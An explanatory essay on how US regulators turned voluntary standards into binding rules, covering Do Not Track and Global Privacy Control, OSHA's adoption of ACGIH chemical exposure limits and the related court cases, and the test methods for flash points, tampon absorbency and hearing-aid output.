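Do Not Track was a signal that a web browser could send to ask every site not to track the user. US Federal Trade Commission staff backed the idea in December 2010, browser makers soon built it in, and W3C formed a group in 2011 to write a standard. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, an American industry body, promised at a White House event that its members would begin to honour browser signals within nine months.

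The promise soon failed. Microsoft decided to switch the signal on by default in its new browser, and the alliance said its members need not honour a choice users had not made themselves. In the W3C group, advertisers and privacy advocates could not agree on what counted as tracking or what a site should stop doing when it received the signal. The alliance left in 2013. W3C closed the group in January 2019 without finishing a standard, because too few sites had adopted the signal.

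Bills in Congress to make Do Not Track binding failed during the same years. The advertisers' promise may have weakened support for them, as the experiments would suggest, but Congress has also failed to pass many other general privacy bills, so the Do Not Track bills might have failed anyway. A 2013 California law required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal but let them ignore it.

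Global Privacy Control, which a group of researchers, publishers and browser companies launched in October 2020, uses a very similar technique, in which the browser sends a short signal with each request. It differs mainly in its legal backing. The California Consumer Privacy Act had already given residents the right to tell businesses to stop selling their personal data, and the state's rules of August 2020 required businesses to accept a browser signal as such a request. The designers could therefore write a signal to fit an existing legal duty. The statute also defined what the recipient must stop doing, which the W3C group had never agreed on.

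In 2022 California enforced the rule against the cosmetics retailer Sephora, which paid $1.2 million to settle a case that included its failure to honour the signal. As of December 2026, businesses covered by the Act must treat the signal as a valid request not to sell a person's data or share it for targeted advertising. The regulations describe which signals qualify but do not name a specification, while the Attorney General's guidance names Global Privacy Control as a qualifying signal. Since January 2026, businesses have also had to show users whether they have processed the signal. From 1 January 2027, another California law will require browser makers to offer a setting that sends such a signal.

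## Numerical limits: workplace chemical exposure

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) had published recommended limits on chemicals in workplace air for about 25 years before the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made them binding on most private US employers in 1971.

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private association, despite its name. Its first members were federal, state and local officials; academics and industry consultants joined within a few years. Its committee on threshold limits issued annual reports starting in 1946. A threshold limit value is the concentration of a substance in air that the committee believes nearly all workers could breathe day after day for a working lifetime without harm. According to OSHA, ACGIH does not intend its values as legal standards and thinks regulators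 should also consider technical and economic factors before adopting one.

### How the 1968 list became law

The Department of Labor made ACGIH's list binding on some employers before OSHA existed. Under the Walsh-Healey Public Contracts Act, which covers firms that sell to the federal government, the department issued a rule that exposures above the values in ACGIH's 1968 booklet "shall be avoided". A contractor that did not avoid them had to provide protective equipment.

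The 1970 safety act gave OSHA a two-year fast track for adopting consensus standards and "any established Federal standard". ACGIH's list could qualify only as an established Federal standard. Howard, who directed the federal research institute for workplace safety (NIOSH) when he wrote *Setting Occupational Exposure Limits*, explains there that ACGIH's values are not consensus standards, because the association does not try to balance interests on its committees or to work in the open. Without the contracting rule, OSHA could not have used the fast track for them.

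OSHA issued the limits twice in 1971. The May version used the values in ACGIH's 1970 booklet. In August OSHA replaced it with its own tables, which took most of their values from ACGIH's 1968 booklet but no longer mentioned ACGIH. OSHA adopted about 400 limits from ACGIH and about 25 from ANSI, according to its *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014).

Many of the numbers were already old. Howard writes that ACGIH had not rigorously reviewed many of the 1968 values since the late 1940s.

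### The two formulas

Most of the limits are averages over an eight-hour shift. To work out a worker's average exposure (E), an employer multiplies each concentration (C) by the number of hours it lasted (T), adds the results and divides by eight:

E = (C₁T₁ + C₂T₂ + … + CₙTₙ) ÷ 8

OSHA's *Air Contaminants* (1993) reprints a worked example from the regulation. A worker spends two hours in air containing 150 parts per million (ppm) of a substance whose limit is 100 ppm, two hours at 75 ppm and four at 50 ppm. The average is (300 + 150 + 200) ÷ 8, or 81.25 ppm, so the employer has complied, even though the worker was exposed to one and a half times the limit for two hours.

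Limits on average exposure give workers poor protection from substances that do harm quickly, so OSHA sets a ceiling for some of these, which exposure may not exceed at any time. If instruments cannot take an instant reading, the employer may use a 15-minute average. The limits OSHA took from ANSI are more complicated. The one for toluene, a common solvent, combines an eight-hour average of 200 ppm with a ceiling of 300 ppm and allows a peak of up to 500 ppm for ten minutes.

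The California Department of Industrial Relations tells employers to divide a worker's total exposure for the day (concentration multiplied by hours) by eight, however long the shift. Ten hours at 90 ppm therefore counts as 112.5 ppm, which exceeds a limit of 100 ppm.

The other formula deals with mixtures. The employer divides the concentration of each substance by that substance's own limit (L) and adds the fractions:

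Eₘ = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

The total must not exceed 1. In the regulation's example, the air contains 500 ppm of a substance with a limit of 1,000 ppm, and 45 ppm and 40 ppm of two others with limits of 200 ppm each. The fractions are 0.5, 0.225 and 0.2, which add up to 0.925, so the mixture is legal. If the third concentration rose from 40 to 60 ppm, the total would be 1.025 and the employer would be in violation, although no substance had gone above half its limit.

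Both calculations determine whether an employer has broken the rule, while the quantity thresholds for chemical plants and the compute thresholds in AI laws determine which firms have duties.

### What carried over: the *Senco* case

ACGIH had printed the mixture formula in an appendix to its booklet. OSHA added the formula to the rule in August 1971 but left out part of ACGIH's text.

| Part | ACGIH's booklet, 1968 | OSHA's rule, August 1971 |
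|---|---|---|
| Limits for single substances | Recommended concentrations | Most values kept |
| Mixture formula | Add the fractions; the total should not exceed 1 | Kept |
| Force of the formula | Users "should" treat effects as additive | Changed to a requirement |
| Substances whose effects do not add up | Compare each one with its own limit | Dropped |
| Revision | New values every year | Dropped |

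The exception in the fourth row covered substances that harm the body independently, for example by affecting different organs. A worker exposed to two such substances, each at half its limit, is not necessarily in as much danger as one exposed to either at its full limit. If the three ingredients of the 1.025 mixture above acted independently, the mixture would be acceptable under ACGIH's exception but would still violate OSHA's text.

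The government also added a requirement that employers first try to meet the limits through engineering or administrative controls, such as ventilation or job rotation. They may rely on respirators only where those controls are not feasible or not enough.

After an inspection in May 1979, OSHA accused Senco Products of exposing several employees to a mixture of three solvents (methyl ethyl ketone, xylene and acetone) above the combined limit. Senco argued that the mixture rule was invalid because OSHA could not make substantive changes to a text it adopted through the fast-track procedure. An administrative judge agreed and dismissed the case because OSHA had made mandatory what ACGIH only advised.

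In *Senco Products, Inc* (1982), two of the three commissioners of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission reversed the dismissal on appeal. They held that OSHA's source was the contracting rule, which used the mandatory "shall", and not the ACGIH booklet. They reasoned that by citing the booklet's concentrations, the rule had also adopted its appendix on mixtures, because in many real workplaces the limits make little sense without a way to combine them.

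The case differed from *Kennecott*, the dispute over scaffold guardrails, in which OSHA itself had changed "should" to "shall". Here the Labor Department had made the change before OSHA adopted the limits. The Fifth Circuit had reasoned the same way about single-substance limits in 1980, in *Deering Milliken v. Marshall*. Under the 1970 act, OSHA could therefore make advice mandatory without public comment, as long as another agency had already made it mandatory for someone, even if only for government contractors.

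The missing exception was harder to defend because it had been part of the contracting rule, and OSHA imposed a stricter duty by dropping it without ordinary rulemaking. The commission held the mixture rule "unenforceable to the extent" that it made employers treat all substances as additive, but did not strike down the whole formula. Nothing in the record showed whether the effects of Senco's three solvents add up, so the commission sent the case back for a judge to decide. If they do, the exception would not have applied to Senco, and Senco could not benefit from its omission.

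The chairman, Rowland, dissented. He thought the contracting rule covered only the concentrations of individual substances, and that an employer reading it would not have guessed that a mixture could break the rule when every ingredient was within its limit. He noted that OSHA had first mentioned mixtures in August 1971, in a revision meant to improve accuracy, which suggested that the agency doubted whether the earlier text covered them. He also argued that the majority had written the exception back into the rule after OSHA had deleted it, although the commission's job was to judge cases, not draft regulations.

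Rowland's concern about fair notice was reasonable, because employers have been unable to learn the enforceable rule from the printed regulation alone since the decision. OSHA reissued the rule in 1993 with the same formula, still without the exception for substances with independent effects. But under Rowland's solution, workers would have lost the mixture rule altogether until OSHA completed an ordinary rulemaking. California avoids the problem by telling employers to compare each substance with its own limit when the effects are independent.

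#### The nuisance-dust limit

A table heading caused a similar dispute, over whether a dust limit covered organic dust. ACGIH had set the limit for "inert or nuisance" dust, meaning dust with no specific limit of its own, and its 1968 booklet listed organic examples such as starch, cellulose and sucrose. OSHA copied the limit into a table headed "Mineral Dusts", but intended it to cover organic dust as well and issued many citations on that basis.

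In *Bunge Corp.* (1986), the review commission held that the heading had not given employers fair notice that the limit applied to organic dust. OSHA had kept ACGIH's number but narrowed its scope by putting it in the wrong table. OSHA later added a footnote and listed the limit again in its main table as "particulates not otherwise regulated". It called these formatting changes because, in its view, the limit's meaning had been the same for over twenty years.

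### The failed update of 1989

Once the two-year window closed, OSHA could change a limit only through ordinary rulemaking. This became harder in 1980, when the Supreme Court threw out OSHA's attempt to lower the benzene limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. The Court required the agency to show first that workers faced a significant risk at the existing limit. As an illustration, it suggested that a reasonable person might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant. Courts also required OSHA to show that industry had the technology to meet a new limit and could afford it.

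ACGIH had no such burden and kept revising its list. By 1987 its limits were stricter than OSHA's for 234 substances, and it had added limits for 168 that OSHA did not regulate (Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport, 1991, *Implications of OSHA's Reliance on TLVs in Developing the Air Contaminants Standard*). In the same years OSHA completed only 13 rules, covering 26 substances.

In January 1989, OSHA tried to catch up by issuing a single rule covering 428 substances. The rule lowered 212 limits, added 164, left 51 unchanged and raised one, for carbon dioxide. The agency discussed more than 2,000 studies, surveyed 5,700 firms and estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year. It had chosen the substances from ACGIH's 1987–88 list, and about 90% of the final limits matched ACGIH's.

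Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, sued. The industry groups argued that OSHA had dealt with too many chemicals too quickly, while the federation thought many of the limits were too weak. It also objected that OSHA had not required employers to measure exposure or offer medical checks. Between them they challenged 23 of the 428 limits.

In July 1992 the Eleventh Circuit annulled all 428 limits in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*. The court accepted that OSHA could cover many substances in one rule and use ACGIH as an expert adviser, but it required evidence to support each limit. OSHA had rarely estimated the risk from a particular substance or explained why it chose a particular limit. For bismuth telluride, it seemed to rely on a single study, which had found almost no effects in animals at exposures several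 times the new limit. It cited no studies for aluminium welding fumes.

The court found that some limits looked too weak and others too strict. OSHA acknowledged that 40 in every 1,000 exposed workers would still die from exposure under its limit for vinyl bromide. Its cost estimates also had gaps. To decide whether dry cleaners could afford a lower limit for the solvent perchloroethylene, OSHA compared their costs with the revenue of the whole personal services sector, which includes funeral homes and barber shops.

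The judges conceded that a single large rule might be the only practical way to update the limits, but they told OSHA to ask Congress for the power to make one. The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court, and OSHA stopped enforcing the new limits on 23 March 1993.

This left American employers under the 1971 limits, which OSHA had adopted without any of the findings that the court now demanded. OSHA had easily put the association's older numbers into law through the fast track, but it had to meet a much higher standard of proof to adopt newer ones. It could not have avoided this by ordering employers to follow ACGIH's latest list, because federal rules generally ban references that automatically include future editions.

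A few parts of the 1989 rule survived. OSHA had settled with the union and the grain industry over grain dust, and the court left that agreement in place, so the new limit of 10 milligrams per cubic metre remained. Some of the 25 states and territories that ran their own safety programmes kept enforcing the 1989 limits under state law.

Because the update was vacated, old units of measurement also caused problems. In one case, OSHA weighed dust instead of counting particles, then cited the employer under a limit of 20 million particles per cubic foot. It argued that this limit equaled 3 milligrams per cubic metre, a conversion from the 1988 proposal for the vacated rule. The Eleventh Circuit found no evidence in the record that the two were equal and rejected the measurement.

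OSHA made a smaller attempt in 1995. It began with 60 priority substances, cut the list to 20 and then studied seven in detail for several years. It issued no new limits for any of them, partly because exposure to some had already fallen and partly because a full analysis of others would have required too much staff and money. The agency has replaced some old limits one substance at a time, including those for lead, cadmium and asbestos.

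### The dispute over corporate influence

While OSHA was preparing the 1989 update, two occupational health consultants, Castleman and Ziem (1988), questioned in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* whether the government should trust ACGIH's list. They reviewed the 1986 edition of the book in which ACGIH explains the basis for each value, and judged that unpublished information from companies had been important for 89 substances and the only basis for another 15. Together these made up more than a sixth of the list.

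Castleman and Ziem acknowledged that other reviewers might have picked slightly different substances. They then tried to obtain the unpublished material and found written copies of far less than half of it. Herbert Stokinger, who had chaired the committee, told them that some of the information had come by telephone.

They also found that the committee had given company employees the main responsibility for reviewing their own firms' products. For example, Theodore Torkelson of Dow worked on Dow's pesticide chlorpyrifos, and James Morgan of DuPont handled several of DuPont's chemicals. When Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official, retired from the committee in 1975, he complained in a letter that most industry representatives had recommended values far too high. Many, he wrote, were well above the levels at which their own plants took action. He gave the example of ethylene glycol,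 which had a limit of 100 ppm, a concentration that volunteers had found intolerable within minutes or seconds.

These assignments began in 1970, so they cannot have shaped the 1968 list that OSHA adopted, though they could have affected the 1987–88 list behind the failed update. The 1968 list relied on industry for data instead. Until the 1970s, government agencies had few laboratories and little access to factories, so most of the existing data on exposure and illness came from companies. Stokinger complained in 1969 that the chemical industry supplied too little data, and called its contribution on new substances "pathetic". The committee could hardly have ignored company data, but it could have kept copies and published them.

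ACGIH maintained that its full committee approved every value and was collectively responsible for it. In 1993 Rappaport, who with Robinson and Paxman had studied OSHA's reliance on ACGIH, credited the association with adopting formal procedures against conflicts of interest.

Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, were not persuaded, writing that the procedures amounted to an understanding that members would raise possible conflicts of interest privately with the chair. ACGIH did not require members to disclose their consulting income, and a typical meeting covered 20 to 30 substances, too many for unpaid volunteers to check one another's work. The association had also removed the unpublished company material from its new edition without reviewing the limits that had depended on it. A commenter on the blog The Pump Handle (2007) wrote that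 ACGIH had changed its procedures after the criticism, but that company employees still took part and the weak limits probably had deeper causes than their presence.

Knowing who drafted a limit is not enough to tell whether it was too high. Roach and Rappaport (1990) tested the limits more directly in *But They Are Not Thresholds*. They went back to the human studies ACGIH had cited in 1976 and extracted 158 sets of data that paired an exposure with its effects. Some of the studies had found harm below the limits they were cited to support. Robinson and colleagues give the example of ethyl ether, which irritated the noses and throats of all ten volunteers at 75% of the limit.

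In 1988, NIOSH told OSHA that the proposed limits for 98 substances were too weak. NIOSH had its own recommended numerical limits for 50 of them, all stricter than the limits OSHA finally issued. OSHA's limit was typically two and a half times as high as NIOSH's. The mean ratio was 71, mostly because of a few chemicals with ratios of up to 1,000.

Robinson and colleagues overstate one part of the case when they write that 104 of ACGIH's values rested only on unpublished allegations. Castleman and Ziem had said this of only 15. Even so, comparisons with published studies and with NIOSH's advice give good reason to think that many of the values were too high, whatever the cause. If the 1989 rule had survived, it would have protected workers better than the 1971 limits did, but it would also have made the weaknesses of a newer list part of the law.

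### Binding and advisory limits today

ACGIH's later revisions have mostly made its values stricter. FACOSH, a council that advises on the safety of federal workers, counted more than 200 values that fell between 1968 and 2011 and about six that rose (*Recommendations for Consideration by the U.S. Secretary of Labor on the Adoption*, 2019).

The next table compares OSHA's limits for several substances with California's, which are also binding, and with NIOSH's recommended limits. The figures come from OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits*, and the Californian ones date from November 2021. All the limits are averages over a shift, which is eight hours for OSHA and California and up to ten hours for NIOSH.

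| Substance | OSHA (binding) | California (binding) | NIOSH (advisory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toluene | 200 ppm | 10 ppm | 100 ppm |
| Styrene | 100 ppm | 50 ppm | 50 ppm |
| Carbon disulfide | 20 ppm | 1 ppm | 1 ppm |
| Ethylene dichloride | 50 ppm | 1 ppm | 1 ppm |
| Perchloroethylene | 100 ppm | 25 ppm | No number; potential carcinogen |
| Fluoride dust | 2.5 mg/m³ | 2.5 mg/m³ | 2.5 mg/m³ |

OSHA's limit for toluene is 200 ppm, ten times the value ACGIH adopted in 2006. California's limit is 10 ppm, so an employer under federal rules may expose workers to twenty times as much toluene as one in California. For perchloroethylene, California's limit is 25 ppm, the same limit OSHA set in 1989 before a court struck it down. Some old limits, such as the one for fluoride, are not out of date.

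These six federal limits came from ANSI, but some limits in OSHA's main table are also old. The federal limit for carbon monoxide is 50 ppm, while ACGIH's value was 25 ppm by 2007. For manganese, Oregon OSHA (2021) reported that both NIOSH and ACGIH recommended significantly more protective levels than the binding ceiling of 5 milligrams per cubic metre.

Parts of the federal government have adopted stricter limits for their own workers and contractors. FACOSH found that the Army used the stricter of OSHA's and ACGIH's limits, while the Navy's first choice was the 1989 limits that the court had vacated. The Department of Energy required its contractors to follow ACGIH's 2005 list wherever it was stricter than OSHA's. That rule gave contractors newer limits than other employers had but, like the 1968 contracting rule, tied them to a single edition.

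OSHA says that many of its exposure limits do not protect workers adequately and recommends that employers consider alternative limits. It cannot fine employers for exceeding an ACGIH limit that it has not adopted, but it does require safety data sheets for hazardous chemicals to list ACGIH's current recommended limit alongside the legal one.

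## Test methods: flash points, tampon absorbency and hearing aids

American rules on flammable waste, tampons and hearing aids specify in detail how to take the measurement, which avoids disputes like OSHA's over whether to weigh dust or count its particles. In all three cases the regulator took the test method from industry or a standards body, but the cut-offs came from a wider range of sources.

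In *Modernizing Ignitable Liquids Determinations* (2019), a proposed rule on flammable waste, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the term "method-defined parameters" for results that depend on the procedure used to get them. A laboratory may know other good ways to measure such a property, but only the prescribed method counts in law.

### Flash points in hazardous-waste law

A liquid's flash point is the lowest temperature at which a flame or spark ignites the vapour above it under set test conditions. Since 1980, American law has classed most liquid wastes with a flash point below 60 °C (140 °F) as hazardous, which brings them under federal rules on storage, transport and disposal. A firm that knows its waste well enough may classify it without testing. If it does test, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Characteristic of ignitability* (40 CFR 261.21) gives it a choice of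 five editions of ASTM standards, which describe two kinds of tester.

#### How the two testers work

The Pensky-Martens tester is a brass cup with a close-fitting lid, a stirrer, a thermometer and a small flame. According to HOERBIGER's *CRC Combustion Hazard Test Services* (2018), a laboratory's guide to its own tests, the operator starts at least 18 °C below the expected flash point, runs the stirrer at 90 to 120 revolutions a minute, and adjusts the flame to 3.2 to 4.8 millimetres across. Under EPA's *Method 1010 Pensky-Martens Closed-Cup Method for Determining Ignitability* (1986), the operator then heats the sample slowly and steadily, stopping the stirrer at regular intervals to dip the flame into the cup, until the vapour ignites.

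Altitude affects the result, because liquids give off vapour more readily at low air pressure. ASTM therefore defines the flash point at a standard pressure of 101.3 kilopascals (kPa). If the vapour ignites at C degrees Celsius and the air pressure is P, the corrected flash point is:

C + 0.25 × (101.3 − P)

In Denver, where the pressure is about 83 kPa, a waste that ignited at 57 °C would have a corrected flash point of about 61.6 °C, so it would not count as an ignitable liquid.

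The Setaflash tester needs only 2 millilitres of liquid. EPA's *Method 1020A Setaflash Closed-Cup Method for Determining Ignitability* (1992) describes a quick test in which the operator injects the sample into the closed cup, sets the temperature to 60 °C, waits one minute and applies the flame. To find the flash point itself, the operator applies the flame every 5 °C until the vapour ignites, then repeats the last interval with a fresh sample in half-degree steps. Thick liquids, and those that form a skin or contain fine suspended solids, need the Pensky-Martens tester because it can stir them.

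The choice of tester can determine whether a waste counts as hazardous. EPA published results for five industrial waste mixtures. One had a flash point of 143.7 °F in the Pensky-Martens tester and 139.3 °F in the Setaflash, and another had 144.7 °F and 129.7 °F. Both tests were permitted, but the two wastes were hazardous only by the Setaflash results. For two of the other three mixtures, the Setaflash result was three or four degrees higher than the Pensky-Martens result.

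When EPA revised the rule, companies asked about conflicting results. In the final rule, *Modernizing Ignitable Liquids Determinations* (2020), EPA replied that a firm need not run every test and should rely on the one that better represents the hazard of its waste. EPA expected most disagreements to come from wastes that are hard to test, poor sampling or inexperienced operators. That may be true in general, but a 15 °F gap is much larger than the scatter in either tester's results for that mixture.

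#### Why EPA chose a closed cup and 60 °C

Choosing a property to measure was easier for EPA than choosing a limit. According to EPA (1980), every agency and professional association it consulted treated flash point as the main sign of a liquid's fire hazard. Industry accepted the tests, which were cheap and had produced many years of data. But there was no agreed limit. The Department of Transportation called a liquid flammable below 100 °F, while Ohio used 175 °F. The National Fire Protection Association's voluntary code had class boundaries at 100 °F and 140 °F.

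EPA chose 140 °F because liquids can get that hot in tanks on sunny days and inside landfills. Most comments on the proposed limit objected to it, and many asked for the transport department's 100 °F instead. EPA responded with fire records showing that materials with flash points above 100 °F had started 18% of the fires in storage buildings, 13% of those in the transport category and 18% of those at open dumps. EPA also asked the transport department to raise its own limit. The department refused, but it has since moved its main cut-off to 60 °C (140 °F).

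A liquid's measured flash point depends on the type of cup used in the test. In an open cup some of the vapour drifts away, so the liquid has to be hotter before it flashes. Several commenters asked EPA to accept an open-cup limit of 100 °F as an alternative, because some reference books gave only open-cup figures. EPA replied that the open-cup equivalent of its 140 °F closed-cup limit would have to be higher than 140 °F, and that it had found no suitable way to convert one into the other. It preferred the closed cup because vapour also collects in drums and buildings, and because the results are easier to reproduce.

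#### Forty years with the same editions

EPA's 1980 rule cited ASTM's 1978 standard for the Setaflash tester and its 1979 standard for the Pensky-Martens tester. In 1981 EPA added the 1980 edition of the Pensky-Martens standard. ASTM kept revising its standards, and in 2002 EPA proposed replacing all three editions with versions from the 1990s. Commenters objected that the new sampling instructions left more air above the liquid in the sample container, so the most flammable ingredients might evaporate before the test. EPA agreed that this needed more study and dropped the change in 2005. ASTM's petroleum committee had written the Pensky-Martens standard for fuels, so a newer edition was not necessarily better for testing waste.

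Meanwhile, the old editions became harder for laboratories to follow. EPA reported that they required mercury thermometers, which NIST had stopped calibrating. Certified para-xylene, the reference liquid for checking the Setaflash, no longer seemed to be on sale, and newer instruments might not heat at the specified rate. Laboratories could not adapt the procedure when testing for hazardous waste, because EPA's *SW-846 Test Method 1010B* forbids it.

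EPA solved the problem by getting the voluntary standards rewritten. According to *Using Standards to Implement the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA)*, its staff worked with a member of ASTM's petroleum subcommittee who also represented Stanhope-Seta, a maker of flash-point testers. They adapted two petroleum standards for waste. ASTM's waste committee approved the new standards, D8174 and D8175, and ASTM published them in 2018. EPA's rule adding them to the list of permitted methods took effect on 8 September 2020.

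The new standards allow digital thermometers, electric sparks and automatic detection of the flash. EPA also kept the three old editions, so a laboratory can still legally use the 1978 procedure in 2026. Some state rules changed even more slowly. In September 2024, the California Code of Regulations' *Characteristic of Ignitability* still cited the editions from 1978 to 1980.

EPA argued that the modern tests were about as precise as the old ones. For the 1980 Pensky-Martens edition, ASTM gives a repeatability (agreement between one operator's results) of 2 °C and a reproducibility (agreement between laboratories) of 3.5 °C. The 2016 edition's figures at 60 °C are 1.74 °C and 4.26 °C. Two competent laboratories could therefore report 58 °C and 61 °C for the same waste, and the law makes no allowance for measurement error. There was less evidence for the new waste standards, because ASTM had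 measured only their repeatability, in a single laboratory, when EPA proposed them.

### Tampon absorbency

In 1980, American doctors reported hundreds of cases of toxic shock syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal bacterial illness. Most of the patients were women who had been using tampons, and more absorbent tampons carried a higher risk. The FDA's first labelling rule, in 1982, required labels advising women to use the least absorbent tampon that met their needs. The advice was hard to follow because each company defined its own sizes, and one brand's "regular" could absorb more than another's "super".

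FDA initially hoped that a voluntary standard would solve this. An ASTM task force of manufacturers, consumer advocates and FDA staff could not agree on uniform absorbency labels, and the effort had failed by the mid-1980s. The consumer group Public Citizen sued FDA over the delay. The agency issued a binding rule on 26 October 1989, now in *User labeling for menstrual tampons* (21 CFR 801.430), which applied to tampons first shipped after 1 March 1990.

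The ASTM talks had failed over labels, but manufacturers already had a test. It uses a device called a syngyna, short for "synthetic vagina", which consists of a glass or clear plastic chamber with a condom stretched through it. FDA's rule sets out these steps:

1. Weigh a dry tampon to the nearest hundredth of a gram and place it inside the condom, in the middle of the chamber.
2. Fill the space around the condom with water at 27 °C, which presses the condom against the tampon.
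3. Pump dyed salt water through a needle to the end of the tampon at 50 millilitres an hour.
4. Stop when the tampon is saturated and the first drop leaves the apparatus.
5. Weigh the tampon again and subtract its dry weight.

The condom used in the tampon absorbency test must have a strength within a set range, measured by the procedure in ASTM's condom standard. The technician must replace it after ten tests or at the end of the day. The result lets buyers compare brands, but it does not show how much blood a tampon would hold in use, because the test fluid is salt water.

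FDA's rule then turns the weight into a word on the box:

| Absorbency | Label |
|---|---|
| 6 g or less | Light ("junior" in the 1989 rule) |
| More than 6 g, up to 9 g | Regular |
| More than 9 g, up to 12 g | Super |
| More than 12 g, up to 15 g | Super plus |
| More than 15 g, up to 18 g | Ultra (added in 2000) |

A regular tampon made by Daye weighs between 1.9 and 2.3 grams dry, according to Innolitics, a firm that summarises applications to FDA. If one weighs 2.10 grams before the test and 9.90 grams after it, it has absorbed 7.80 grams, which is in the regular range.

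Because tampons vary, the manufacturer must test enough of them to be 90% confident that at least 90% of individual tampons fall within the range on the box. Suppose 30 tampons absorb 7.8 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 grams. If the results follow a normal distribution, the interval that meets FDA's condition is 7.8 ± (2.025 × 0.5), or about 6.8 to 8.8 grams, and the company can use the "regular" label. With the same average but a standard deviation of 0.7 grams, the interval would run from 6.4 to 9.2 grams, and the label would be unlawful.

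FDA has since changed the absorbency terms but not the test or the original range boundaries. FDA (2000) added "ultra" because tampons that absorbed 15 to 18 grams had no standard term. FDA's *Medical Devices; Labeling for Menstrual Tampons; Ranges of Absorbency* (2004) replaced "junior" with "light".

British manufacturers use the same kind of test under a voluntary code. The *UK Code of Practice for Tampon Manufacturers and Distributors*, published by their trade association, AHPMA, has six classes marked with droplet symbols, each covering a range of 3 grams. The European industry body EDANA publishes the test method. Most of the American classes also cover 3 grams, but the symbols and their number differ.

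### Hearing aids

FDA's hearing-aid rule of February 1977 required manufacturers to publish technical data, including maximum output, amplification, distortion and internal noise, and to obtain the figures using the test procedures in ANSI S3.22, a voluntary standard from 1976. The rule did not limit the devices' output. FDA has updated the citation several times, for example moving to the 2003 edition in 2008.

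To measure maximum output under S3.22, a technician puts the aid in a sound-insulated test box and attaches it to a coupler, a cavity of 2 cubic centimetres that stands in for the closed-off ear canal. The technician turns the volume fully up and plays tones of 90 decibels (dB) at a range of frequencies. A microphone in the coupler records the output at each frequency.

For some other measurements, the technician must turn the aid down so that it is not working at its limit. They play 60 dB tones and adjust the volume until the average output at three frequencies is 17 dB below the average maximum. If the average maximum is 110 dB, the output should be 93 dB, so the aid is adding 33 dB. This standard setting makes figures from different aids easier to compare, since each manufacturer would otherwise choose the setting that gave its product the best results.

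S3.22 limits how far a hearing aid may differ from the figures its manufacturer publishes. It sets no maximum output for all aids. FDA's 1977 rule added a threshold of 132 dB, but only required a warning that aids above it might damage the user's remaining hearing.

#### Output limits for over-the-counter aids

In 2017 Congress told FDA to create a category of hearing aids that adults with mild to moderate hearing loss could buy without seeing a professional. Since no audiologist would check these aids on the buyer, FDA needed to limit how loud they could be.

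Two sets of private recommendations already existed. In January 2017 the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which represents electronics companies, published ANSI/CTA-2051, a standard for personal sound amplifiers that set a maximum of 120 dB. In 2018 four associations of audiologists and hearing-aid specialists recommended a maximum of 110 dB. They also wanted to limit gain, the amount by which an aid amplifies sound, to 25 dB.

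FDA's October 2021 proposal was closer to the electronics companies' figure, but its August 2022 final rule was closer to the hearing professionals'. Both allowed a higher output for aids with input-controlled compression, which reduces amplification as the surrounding sound gets louder.

| Source | Maximum output | Maximum with compression | Gain limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTA standard, 2017 | 120 dB | 120 dB | None |
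| Four professional associations, 2018 | 110 dB | 110 dB | 25 dB |
| FDA proposal, 2021 | 115 dB | 120 dB, if the aid also had a volume control | None |
| FDA final rule, 2022 | 111 dB | 117 dB | None |

Small differences in decibels are large differences in sound energy. By lowering the general limit from 115 to 111 dB, FDA cut the permitted energy by about 60%. The 117 dB limit still allows five times as much energy as the associations' 110 dB. FDA said it lowered the limits to reduce the risk of over-amplification. The final rule, which took effect on 17 October 2022, also required a volume control on every over-the-counter aid.

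For hearing aids, FDA kept more of the industry test method than of the industry output limit. The output limit in 21 CFR 800.30 applies to an aid tested at full volume with a 90 dB tone and a coupler, the same basic conditions as in S3.22. For frequency response, which describes how evenly an aid amplifies different pitches, the rule cites the procedure in CTA's standard.

### Whether methods survive better than pass marks

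The table records what happened to the voluntary texts and industry practices behind these rules.

| Rule | Kept | Changed | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash point | ASTM's closed-cup tests | Petroleum tests adapted for waste in 2018 | Nothing major | Cut-off of 60 °C for waste |
| Tampon absorbency | Syngyna test | Companies' size names given fixed meanings | Each company's freedom to define its sizes | Ranges in grams; sampling requirement |
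| Hearing-aid data | S3.22 test procedures | Later editions cited | Nothing major | Duty to publish results; warning above 132 dB |
| Over-the-counter aids | CTA's frequency-response procedure and several sound-quality limits | Maximum output, from 120 dB to 111 or 117 dB | Nothing major | Compulsory volume control |

The test methods carried over into these government rules better than the pass marks did. A likely reason is that a shared method helps nearly everyone who has to compare results, while a pass mark determines whose waste costs more to dump or whose product has to change. The comments on EPA's 1980 rule fit this explanation, since a few commenters disputed the test cup but far more disputed the 140 °F limit.

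Once in law, however, the pass marks have been at least as durable. The 60 °C limit has not changed since 1980, although EPA had to find new test methods because the old equipment was becoming unavailable. The boundaries between tampon sizes have not changed since 1989. An agency can keep a numerical limit for decades, whether or not it is still a good one, because the limit does not depend on equipment that can wear out or go off the market.

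Some pass marks also carried over into law. OSHA adopted hundreds of numerical workplace exposure limits, and FDA kept several of CTA's sound-quality limits for over-the-counter hearing aids. An aid's internal noise may not exceed 32 decibels, and its frequency range must extend from 250 hertz or lower to at least 5,000 hertz. FDA did change the CTA limit that protects the user's hearing.

A numerical limit can carry over into law without a test of the property it stands for. Wine and latex paint can flash at low temperatures but will not keep burning, because they are mostly water. Commenters complained that EPA's 1978 proposal would make these products hazardous waste, and some suggested testing whether a liquid sustains a flame. Two such tests were still in development, and EPA had no data linking alcohol content to its flash-point limit. "For the time being", it copied the transport department's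 exemption for watery solutions with less than 24% alcohol.

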